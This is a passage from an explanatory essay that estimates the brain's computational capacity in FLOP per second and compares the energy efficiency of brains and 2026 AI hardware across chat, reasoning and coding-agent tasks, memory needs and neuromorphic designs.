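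Scaling from the retina to the whole brain gives different answers depending on whether one counts neurons, synapses or energy use. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. Scaling Moravec's figure by these ratios gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain, while scaling the figures from the newer networks gives 1e16 to 1e20. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 100 million, even though neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well.

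Estimates based on the visual cortex span a narrower range, but only because of the guesses that go into them. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 1e9 FLOP to label a picture and is about as accurate as a person on a standard test. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. That is half what the salamander network uses for a small black-and-white patch, which suggests that predicting a cell's spikes can take much more computation than doing a useful task with an image.

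Scaling up requires two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of classification. The other is how much bigger the program would have to be to match people fully, since image classifiers still made mistakes on unfamiliar pictures that people would not. In Carlsmith's middle case the share is 0.01 to 0.1 percent and the program has to be 100 times bigger:

1e10 × 100 / 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s

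1e10 × 100 / 0.0001 = 1e16 FLOP/s

His low case gives 1e13 to 1e14 and his high case 3e16 to 3e17. He admits that he more or less made up both inputs, and the first may not have a true value. The visual cortex also responds to an animal's movements and to where it thinks it is, often in the same neurons that respond to images, so no fixed part of it is simply a classifier. The estimate also depends on the choice of program, since one that also locates each object in the picture uses about 300 times as much computation.

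Estimates based on other tasks are lower. In 2019, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, scaled up from speech recognition and translation programs and got 1e12 and 1e13 FLOP per second. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low. They can't support more than that, because the guesses behind them could easily be off by as much as the width of the range.

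### A ceiling from physics

The third method, the limit method, uses Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer formulated in 1961. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit leaves the cell in one known state, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. For a brain at 310 kelvin, the minimum is

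1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3e-21 joules per bit

Dividing 20 watts by 3e-21 joules gives about 7e21 erasures per second.

An ordinary FLOP also erases bits, because it takes in two numbers and returns one. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal conventional computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 9e20 such operations per second. Existing multiplier designs also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 1e19 per second.

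These limits are a check on the highest estimates of F. The figure from Beniaguev's network, 2e21 FLOP/s, would leave between three and four erasures for each FLOP, too few for 8-bit arithmetic. Dettmers's figure is also slightly over the limit. Both estimates could still be right, because the brain doesn't do ordinary arithmetic, but their defenders have to explain how the brain gets the same results with so little energy.

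The brain's actual computation is probably far below the ceiling. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the calculation to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send a single bit along its axon, the fiber that carries its spikes. In principle, moving a bit doesn't require erasing anything.

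Lennie's figure of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike shows how large the overestimate could be. Each molecule supplies about 20 kT, so a spike uses about 5e10 kT. Landauer's minimum is 0.7 kT per bit, so the limit method allows about 70 billion erasures per spike. Roughly half of the spike's energy goes to its effects on other neurons, but much of the rest only moves the signal. Counting only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert attribute to computation in the cortex would lower the ceiling from 7e21 erasures per second to about 3e19.

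F could exceed even the higher figure, because erasures and FLOP measure different things. The brain's chemistry might use little energy to do something that a digital computer could imitate only with a great deal of arithmetic. In theory, a computer can also avoid erasing bits by keeping its intermediate results. Wolpert doubted that this would save energy overall, because a machine has to clear its memory before it can be used again. He accepted the calculation as a first pass but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project, because the brain takes in new information continuously and Landauer's original formula covers a much simpler case.

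Some biological processes come close to the limit. Wolpert and his coauthors found that ribosomes, which build proteins, use only about 100 times the minimum energy for the computation involved. Wolpert expected neurons to be much less efficient, though he didn't know. How close the whole brain comes to physical limits is a separate dispute. The limit method is useful for estimating F mainly because it makes figures far above 1e21 hard to believe.

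### Comparing communication

The last approach, the communication method, compares how quickly brains and computers move information internally. A well-designed machine shouldn't have much more capacity for arithmetic than its wiring can supply with data, so the speed of its internal communication might indicate how much computation it can do.

Carlsmith mentions two estimates based on the brain's communication, neither of which he checked. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of a V100, an Nvidia data center chip. If the same is true of computation, 1e14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. AI Impacts, a research group, used a standard test of how fast supercomputers can trace connections through a large network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one connection traced and estimated that the brain traces 2e13 to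 6e14 connections per second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could trace per second, so a brain with the same ratio would have about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100. The ratio in the second answer also depends on how engineers divided their budgets between arithmetic and wiring, and we have little reason to expect the brain to have evolved the same split. Of the four methods, this one is currently the least informative.

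### Arguments for a lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes revises Carlsmith's main calculation downward. He argues that 1e14 synapses is a much better guess than 1e15, because the higher number is based on the assumption that all neurons have as many synapses as the pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and one FLOP per spike to 100, since some of what dendrites do may amount to simple logical operations.

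Those choices give 1e13 FLOP/s for imitating the brain's neurons. Byrnes then argues that an AGI wouldn't need to imitate them, because its designers could program the brain's learning algorithm directly. He estimates that this would reduce the figure by another factor of perhaps 100, to about 1e11, though he doesn't justify that factor. His published figure of 1e14 is therefore a deliberately cautious upper limit.

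The gap in computation between imitating a machine and doing its job can be even larger than in his Super Nintendo example. Some programs simulate an old game's circuits transistor by transistor. As of 2011, the fastest available computer could not simulate *Pong*, a game from 1972, this way at full speed, though any programmer could write a version of *Pong* that ran easily.

Carlsmith makes the same point by applying his own method to a chip. A V100 has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2e19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

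Similar reductions in computation may be possible for the brain. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity, which a digital chip could store as a single number. One study suggests that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith said that in further research he would investigate this kind of redundancy first, and he finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger overall than those for a higher one.

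These analogies show that counting parts can greatly overestimate the computation needed, but not that it does so for the brain. Engineers can replace a simulated calculator with a single multiplication because they know that the calculator multiplies. Nobody yet knows the equivalent shortcut for a circuit in the cortex. If evolution has already made neurons efficient at the task, the reduction could be small. The factor of 100 therefore partly assumes that someone will discover the algorithm, and a small actor can't use it without that knowledge.

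Another objection came from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who accepted his figure of 1e14 FLOP per second for the brain but argued that a graphics card would need about 1e17. Such cards reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Connections in the cortex are sparse, so most of the entries in a grid representing them would be zeros. The commenter assumed 1e15 entries, including the zeros, updated 100 times per second. On this view, both figures are correct, because the higher one includes the operations spent on zeros. Byrnes expects a good program to avoid most of this waste by running the algorithm in a form that suits the chip instead of copying the brain's wiring.

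### Choosing a value for F

Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 is necessary. These two views would still allow a probability of nearly one half for values from 1e15 to 1e21. He also warns that the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists in general are.

Some AI forecasters expect more computation to be necessary. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that running an AI that could match people on a set of tests would take 3e17 FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appeared. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that the forecasters were imagining larger versions of existing programs, in which case their figure has little bearing on what the brain shows to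 be possible.

A value of 1e15 FLOP per second is a reasonable working estimate. It is close to the middle of the main calculation's range and within the range estimated from the visual cortex. The highest estimates are based mostly on the computation needed to predict neurons in detail, while the lowest assume shortcuts that nobody has yet found. The methods share many uncertain facts about the brain, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence, and values from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second all remain plausible.

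If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5e13 FLOP per joule and 6.3e23 FLOP over an upbringing of 6.3e8 seconds. The total would be 6.3e21 FLOP at 1e13 FLOP/s and 6.3e25 FLOP at 1e17 FLOP/s.

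## Comparing the energy cost of running a brain and running an AI model

If F is 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule, about 50 times as many as a 2026 AI chip. A language model can still produce a word of text with less energy than a person's brain uses while speaking one, because the model does far less computation per word than F implies for the brain. The brain and AI hardware can also be compared by memory, which largely determines how many chips an AGI would need.

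### Energy per operation

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia lists several peak speeds for Rubin, its 2026 data center GPU, because a chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. The company estimates that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which allows 2,500 watts for each, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

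| Size of numbers | Peak FLOP/s per GPU | Peak FLOP per joule at 2,500 W |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4e15 | 1.6e12 |
| 8-bit | 1.75e16 | 7e12 |
| 4-bit | 3.5e16 | 1.4e13 |

The 8-bit row is the fairest match for the brain if Carlsmith is right that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. The choice of precision affects the comparison a good deal. Scientific supercomputers use 64-bit numbers, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the efficiency of one of the largest, El Capitan, at 5.9e10 FLOP per joule. Comparing the brain with El Capitan would give a hardware factor of about 850.

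A peak rate assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. To see how far real work falls short, we can use measurements by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?* They ran Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on a B200, the Nvidia GPU that preceded Rubin. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At best, the GPU used 0.151 joules for each token the model wrote. A token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so the GPU achieved

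2 × 3.2e10 / 0.151 = 4.2e11 FLOP per joule

Sharma lists the B200's 16-bit peak as 4e12 FLOP per joule, but that is a "sparse" rating, which counts operations the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The ordinary peak is half that, about 2e12, so the GPU achieved roughly a fifth of it.

Nvidia's 2,500 watts per GPU may also be too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that data centers with chips of the B200's generation draw 2.44 times as much power as the GPUs alone. This estimate is the product of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for networking and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and power losses. Sharma puts the power of a Rubin GPU at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Multiplying even 1,800 watts by 2.44 gives 4,400 watts, which would lower the 8-bit peak to 4e12 FLOP per joule.

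A fifth of 4e12 to 7e12 is about 1e12. Sharma adopts the same figure for sustained AI work in 2026, after allowing for memory access, network traffic, cooling and idle time. At an F of 1e15, the hardware factor is therefore

5e13 / 1e12 = 50

| F (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Power a chip would need at 1e12 FLOP per joule | Hardware factor | Same, using the chip's 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
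| 1e13 | 5e11 | 10 W | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1e15 | 5e13 | 1,000 W | 50 | 7 |
| 1e17 | 5e15 | 100,000 W | 5,000 | 700 |

The chip is twice as efficient as the brain if F is 1e13, but the brain is 5,000 times as efficient as the chip if F is 1e17. Uncertainty about the brain therefore changes the hardware factor 10,000-fold, while confusing peak with achieved rates changes it about sevenfold.

Two other estimates are somewhat lower than 50. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain uses 30 times less energy for similar throughput, based on about 10 watts for the brain and 300 for a GPU running at its peak. In the review *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation. At 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, a brain with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses performs 3.5e12 to 3.5e13 operations per joule, or 3.5 to 35 times the chip's 1e12. Most of the 170 AI chips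 in a survey he used fell below the low end of the brain's range. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it, though such ratings usually describe peak performance.

AI chips are also becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, they would become 50 times as efficient in about 12 years. Olin-Ammentorp expects that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within a decade. The trend may not last, though. Sharma notes that Rubin does not clearly beat the B200 in peak operations per joule, because its power use rose along with its speed.

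### Energy per word

Operations matter only for what they produce, so Olin-Ammentorp also compared people and language models by energy per word. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Using published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia data center GPUs, and assuming two tokens per word, he found that the models used clearly less energy per word. On the same assumption, Chung and colleagues' measurement of Qwen 3 32B gives 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of what the brain uses.

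If F is 1e15, the brain does more operations per joule than the GPU but uses more energy per word, because it does far more operations for each word. At 200 words a minute, a word takes 0.3 seconds, in which the brain does the equivalent of 3e14 FLOP. Qwen 3 32B does about 1.3e11 FLOP for two tokens, roughly 2,300 times less. The GPU in this measurement got about 120 times fewer FLOP from each joule than the brain does, so the model used about 20 times less energy per word (2,300 / 120).

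That advantage would mean more if the words were equally good, but the comparison doesn't measure quality, and a 32-billion-parameter model cannot do everything a person in conversation can. Olin-Ammentorp also counts the brain's full 20 watts, including the energy it uses for seeing, hearing and running the body. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy a person uses to produce a word, but less so for estimating how much energy language itself requires.

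Using conversation for the comparison, however, favors the brain. Someone who takes an hour to write 500 words uses 144 joules per word, 24 times as much as in speech. Olin-Ammentorp defends the speaking rate by noting that speech conveys about ten bits per second, a rate similar to that of solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game. But a person may think for an hour before saying one useful sentence, and a model may write thousands of intermediate tokens before giving a short answer. For difficult work, therefore, energy per finished task is a better measure than energy per word.

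### Reasoning and agent tasks

Chung and colleagues tested 46 AI models on seven kinds of task. In ordinary conversation, the language models wrote an average of 717 tokens per answer, and the GPUs used 184 joules, as much as a brain uses in nine seconds. On graduate-level science questions, with the models reasoning at length, answers averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, which a brain uses in just under four minutes. The brain of a person who spent half an hour on such a question would use 36,000 joules. A model that gets the question right therefore uses less energy than the person's brain, even if the rest of the data center more than doubles the model's energy use.

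An AI agent works on a task by calling a language model many times and using tools such as a code editor between calls. Each call includes most of the text accumulated so far, so the model reads far more than it writes. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output. The system had already processed about 63,000 of the input tokens and could reuse the stored results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which tracked eight leading models on real programming problems, attributes most of the extra tokens in agent work to input.

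In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates the electricity used by his own work with a coding agent over eight weeks in 2026. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens, 96 percent of them stored text that the model was rereading. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. No one metered the electricity, and his range for the total is 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Averaged over the eight weeks, day and night, 170 kilowatt-hours is 126 watts, six times the power of his brain and slightly more than that of his whole body.

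Published estimates for AI tasks are hard to compare because some include only the GPUs and others the whole data center. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates from 13 sources and converts them to one standard that includes the servers and the facility. The first three rows below use its central values. The last two are whole-server measurements from *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) for one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model running on a server with two GPUs.

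| Task | Energy | Time for a 20 W brain to use as much | Time for a 100 W person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Competition math problem, single copy | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Software repair by an agent, single copy | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8 hours |

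The chat figure is the most reliable. Five independent estimates for widely used assistants agree within a factor of 1.8, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, gives a similar median of 0.31 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. For reasoning, nine of Bahi's ten estimates come from one modeling study, and they range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours with error margins included. The agent figure is based on token counts by Hausfather and one other analyst.

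For each task, the last two columns give a break-even time. A coding agent that spends 150 watt-hours on a job uses less energy than a programmer's brain if the job would take the programmer more than 7.5 hours. Bahi's figures include the data center, so the whole person is arguably the fairer comparison, which lowers the break-even time to 1.5 hours. Neither the brain nor the machine uses less energy on every task. The machine's advantage shrinks when it writes or rereads a lot of text, and it can disappear when only one copy is running.

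### How batching lowers the energy per word

To write one token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, nearly all of them in a model like Qwen 3 32B. Fetching them takes about the same energy whether the GPU then uses them for one request or for a hundred. Companies with many users therefore process requests in batches. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of b requests with a simple formula:

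E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k / b

Suppose that fetching a model's parameters takes 20 joules and each request adds 0.2 joules. A single request would use 20.2 joules per token, while each request in a batch of 100 would use 0.4 joules, because all 100 share the energy used to fetch the parameters.

According to its specifications, a Rubin GPU can read 1.92e13 bytes per second from its memory. If each parameter takes up one byte and needs 2 FLOP, a single request can use at most 3.8e13 FLOP/s, or 0.2 percent of the GPU's 8-bit peak. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would take a batch of about 450 requests.

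Larger batches make each user wait longer, and each request needs its own memory for its accumulated text. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once on one B200, but only 128 science questions, because the reasoning was much longer. The smaller batch is part of the reason its energy per token rose from 0.151 joules for conversations to 0.312 joules for science questions.

Luo and colleagues' server used 29.8 joules per token when it solved math problems one at a time, without batching. When it handled a stream of chat requests, up to about 20 of them in parallel, it used 0.92 joules per token, 32 times less. Sharing the parameters across a batch of 20 can reduce energy use by at most a factor of 20, so other differences between the two workloads must explain part of the gap. According to the Microsoft study, estimates of a commercial service's energy use are usually off by a factor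 of 4 to 20 when they are based on a system that isn't run like one.

The math problems came from the AIME, an American competition that gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A student's brain uses 14,400 joules in that time. The model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem and used 313,000 joules, nearly 22 times as much. At the server's batched rate of 0.92 joules per token, the same number of tokens would have taken about 9,700 joules, less than the student's brain. Long reasoning uses somewhat more energy per token than chat, so the true batched figure would be higher, perhaps about the same as the student's.

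Agents use more energy per token. On the software repairs, the server used 58 joules for each token the model wrote, 63 times the batched rate. As text accumulated, each step took longer to process, and while the agent ran tests or searched files, the GPUs were almost idle but the rest of the server kept drawing power.

A chip uses less energy per request when it processes many requests together, whereas a brain always runs a single mind. The hardware factor therefore depends on how the chips are used. On the math problems, the server achieved 2 × 2.7e10 / 29.8 = 1.8e9 FLOP per joule, which makes the hardware factor about 28,000 at an F of 1e15. Rubin's specifications suggest a factor of about 3,000 for a single request, if the GPU still draws its full 2,500 watts. The factor of 50 applies to chips with plenty of parallel work, including chips used for training, which processes many pieces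 of text at once.

A small actor could recover much of the discount by running many copies together, each on a different part of a problem, though this doesn't help with work that depends on one long chain of thought. Even without the discount, the electricity may be affordable. Byrnes calculates in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than his local minimum wage. At 28,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost about $55 an hour. The number of chips needed to hold the model could matter more than the electricity.

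### Memory

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's storage by multiplying its synapses by 4.7 bits each:

1e14 × 4.7 / 8 = 5.9e13 bytes, or 59 terabytes

If the brain has 1e15 synapses, storing one value for each would take 590 terabytes. In a survey of 170 AI chips, the largest memory on any chip was 288 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has the same amount, so storing the values would take between 205 and 2,050 Rubin GPUs, depending on the number of synapses.

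Cannell's estimate that a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 GPUs comes from the same kind of count. He also calculates that reading 1e15 bits from memory 3 centimeters away uses about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second would draw 300 kilowatts. If 1,000 copies of the network shared each reading, the memory reads alone would draw 300 watts per copy, 15 times the power of a brain.

Byrnes thinks that counting synapses greatly overstates the memory an AGI would need. He reasons that about 10 percent of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge language models have, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He compares this knowledge with what compressed language models hold and estimates it at about 1e10 bits. That implies 1e11 bits for the whole cortex, or roughly his original limit of 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25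 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes suspects that even this rate is too high.

Byrnes suggests that the brain could have a thousand synapses for every bit because a synapse has to be present wherever the brain uses a piece of information, so a fact involved in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, many small patches each have to learn separately how to detect edges, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in the image.

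He later corrected the argument twice. The first correction raised the limit to 100 gigabytes to account for people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. With good compression, those books would fit in about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorized phone books, which compress poorly. The new limit is still far below 59 terabytes, but it exceeds the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, the single gaming card in Byrnes's headline claim. An AGI that needed all 100 gigabytes would no longer fit on that card, but it would fit on one Rubin GPU.

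His second correction was to separate useful information from capacity. A huge model trained on a single token has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. Byrnes came to think that a learner needs spare capacity to track a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, until it has evidence for the few worth keeping. Similarly, training a large model and then compressing it usually works better than training a small one from the start. Byrnes believes an AGI must keep learning on the job, so it might need much more than 100 gigabytes of memory. He still doubts that memory will be the obstacle. He guesses that the brain uses this extra capacity in less than 1 percent of its synaptic activity and that a compact store of settled beliefs could handle the rest.

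Cannell's main objection is that compressed information takes more computation to use. Some programs store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but they have to run the whole network to work out each point. With a larger data structure, a program can look up a point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain takes the second approach, using many synapses and little computation per thought, and that compressing its knowledge into 100 gigabytes would greatly increase the computation.

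Byrnes replied that if the brain were saving computation this way, it should do more thinking per FLOP than a compact model. He compared the brain's language areas over 0.3 seconds with one training step of GPT-3 on a single token, and found that GPT-3 used about a tenth as many FLOP. Cannell redid the calculation and got roughly equal amounts. Both calculations assume that a token is equivalent to a thought, so they are weak evidence.

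Current evidence fits Byrnes better for a finished system and Cannell better for one that is still learning. Language models of a few hundred gigabytes already store far more facts than any person knows, so knowledge alone doesn't seem to require memory on the scale of the brain's synapses. It is unclear whether learning as people do requires that much, and a small actor's prospects depend on the answer. A group that rents 1,000 Rubin GPUs has 288 terabytes of memory, which is nearly 3,000 times Byrnes's limit, about five times the lower synapse-based estimate, and half the higher one.

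## Explaining the hardware gap: memory layout, sparse activity, analog signals and low precision

At an F of 1e15, the brain uses 0.02 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the equivalent of one FLOP, while a 2026 AI chip doing sustained work uses about 1 picojoule, which gives the hardware factor of 50. Several physical differences contribute to this gap, and engineers have already built some of the brain's advantages into digital chips. A group that has to buy or rent its hardware can get those advantages but not the rest.

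### Mead's accounting

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead tried to work out where a computer's energy goes. Mead, a chip designer at Caltech, founded neuromorphic engineering. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations per second on 1 watt, or 1e-7 joules per operation. He estimated that the brain performs 1e16 synaptic operations per second on a few watts, or roughly 1e-16 joules each, which made it a billion times more efficient.

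Yet switching a single transistor took only about 1e-13 joules, a millionth of the energy used by a digital operation. Mead attributed a factor of 100 to wiring, because most of the energy went into charging wires rather than transistors. He attributed the remaining factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that had to switch for each operation.

He thought the brain's advantage lay mostly in how it used its components, and he didn't think nervous tissue had any special physics that electronics lacked. A nerve membrane controls its current with a large population of ion channels, much as a transistor does with a large population of electrons.

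Mead assumed that each synapse receives ten spikes per second, while Carlsmith's range is 0.1 to 1. At an F of 1e15, a brain operation takes about 200 times as much energy as Mead thought. He also expected digital chips to improve only another hundredfold, to 1e-9 joules per operation, but they have since reached about 1e-12, 100,000 times better than in 1990. Dividing Mead's billionfold gap by 200 and then by 100,000 leaves a factor of 50.

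Stanford's *Our Technology*, the web page of a lab that builds neuromorphic chips, credits Mead with correctly predicting a ten-million-fold energy gap between one computer instruction and one synaptic event. But the energy of an instruction on a general-purpose processor is mostly overhead. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on a processor of the kind used in phones, of which a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032. On AI chips, one instruction starts a block of multiplications, which reduces the overhead to about 20 percent of the energy of the arithmetic. Digital designers have thus recovered much of Mead's factor of 10,000 without changing the physics of their circuits.

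### Storage at the synapse

A synapse stores the strength it applies, so only the spikes have to travel, whereas a GPU also has to move its parameters. Moving a bit takes energy because a current has to charge the wire. According to Dally, this costs about 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimeter on a chip, while an addition costs 0.001 picojoules per bit. Moving a number by a hundredth of a millimeter therefore uses as much energy as adding it to another. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from main memory and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a single request to a language model uses the following energy for each 16-bit parameter:

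fetching: 16 × 5 = 80 picojoules

arithmetic: 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 picojoules

Fetching the parameter uses about 270 times as much energy as computing with it. In a batch of 270 requests, each request's share of the fetching would use no more energy than its arithmetic.

This is the main reason the hardware factor rises from 50 for well-batched work to between 3,000 and 28,000 for a single request. Storage at the synapse therefore gives a single mind an advantage of roughly 60 to 560 times, but gives little advantage to many copies running together.

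The brain does have to move signals between neurons, but *Brain Efficiency* estimates that there are about 10,000 synapse strengths for each of these signals. Sending only the neurons' outputs would cut Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts for memory reads to 30 watts.

Digital chips can also keep their parameters next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In Google's TPU, an AI chip in use since 2015, numbers pass directly from each arithmetic unit to its neighbor. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, reports Google's claim that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as ordinary processors and GPUs of its generation. IBM's NorthPole, described in *Science* in 2023, has no separate memory chips. Running ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100. IBM had first adapted the network to use low-precision numbers.

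The V100 was a fair baseline in one respect, since it and NorthPole were made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. But the V100 dates from 2017. If the efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years, a GPU from 2023 would be about eight times as efficient, which would reduce NorthPole's lead to a factor of three. The comparison with a newer GPU is more useful to a buyer, although a NorthPole made with newer technology would improve too.

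The larger problem is capacity. Memory on the same chip as the arithmetic normally takes six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that these memory cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of this memory. An AGI that needed 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised limit, would fit on one Rubin GPU but would take about 450 NorthPole chips, so saving energy this way means buying many more chips.

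### Few neurons active at once

At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only 0.1 to 1 percent of the brain's neurons fire in any 10-millisecond window. A silent neuron causes almost no work at the synapses it feeds, but a GPU that multiplies full matrices also computes the zeros that represent silent neurons. To follow the same activity in 10-millisecond steps, the GPU would do 100 to 1,000 times as many operations as there are synaptic events.

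The brain's wiring is sparse too. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point out that the energy use of dense AI hardware grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the brain's grows linearly. If every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling both layers quadruples the connections. But a cortical neuron has several thousand connections however large the cortex is.

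The advantage of sparse activity is easy to count twice. The main method of estimating F counts only the spikes that arrive, so F is already lower because most neurons are silent. That silence doesn't also increase the number of FLOP the brain gets from a joule. Sparse activity belongs in the hardware factor only to the extent that a chip can't skip operations on zeros.

Software can copy part of the brain's sparse activity. Many recent language models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. Memory traffic falls by less, because the requests in a large batch use different experts and the chip still has to fetch most of them. Nvidia's GPUs can also skip half the parameters in a network if the skipped ones are zeros arranged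 in a regular pattern. Irregular zeros are harder to exploit because tracking their positions also takes energy.

Neuromorphic chips handle irregular activity directly. Intel's Loihi 2 sends messages between its artificial neurons only when one of them fires. In 2025, researchers working with Intel adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to it. In preliminary tests, Loihi 2 produced up to three times as many tokens per second as a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices, and used half the energy. Converting the model to low-precision numbers did not reduce its accuracy. However, the GPU was running conventional language models of similar size, so some of the gain came from the model rather than the chip. The twofold energy saving is also much smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold saving that the brain's firing rates might suggest.

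### Low precision

AI chips have been moving toward the roughly 4.7-bit precision of a synapse. The energy needed for a digital multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the energy needed to move a number grows linearly. Going from 16 bits to 4 should therefore cut the energy for multiplication by a factor of about 16 and the energy for movement by a factor of 4. Rubin's 4-bit peak speed is about 9 times its 16-bit peak.

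The difficulty with low precision is keeping the model accurate. Dally describes a small Nvidia test chip that ran BERT-Base, an early language model, on a reading comprehension test where it normally scores 87.5. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered its score by 81 points. When the designers gave each group of 64 numbers its own scale, the score fell by only 0.5.

The chip answered 539 questions per joule, and each took 35 billion multiplications and as many additions:

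539 × 7e10 = 3.8e13 operations per joule

At an F of 1e15, the brain gets 5e13. So a digital circuit has come close to the brain's efficiency on a real but narrow task. But the test chip measured 0.15 square millimeters and had 141 kilobytes of memory, so nearly all of the model had to come from outside it, and the measurement excludes energy used off the chip. The result suggests that digital arithmetic isn't what keeps AI hardware behind the brain.

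### Adding with currents

In an analog circuit, physical quantities such as voltages and currents represent numbers directly. An artificial synapse can multiply its input voltage by its strength by letting through a current proportional to both, while a digital chip has to switch thousands of transistors to do one multiplication. When many such currents meet in one wire, they add up without extra circuitry. A neuron sums its inputs in a similar way.

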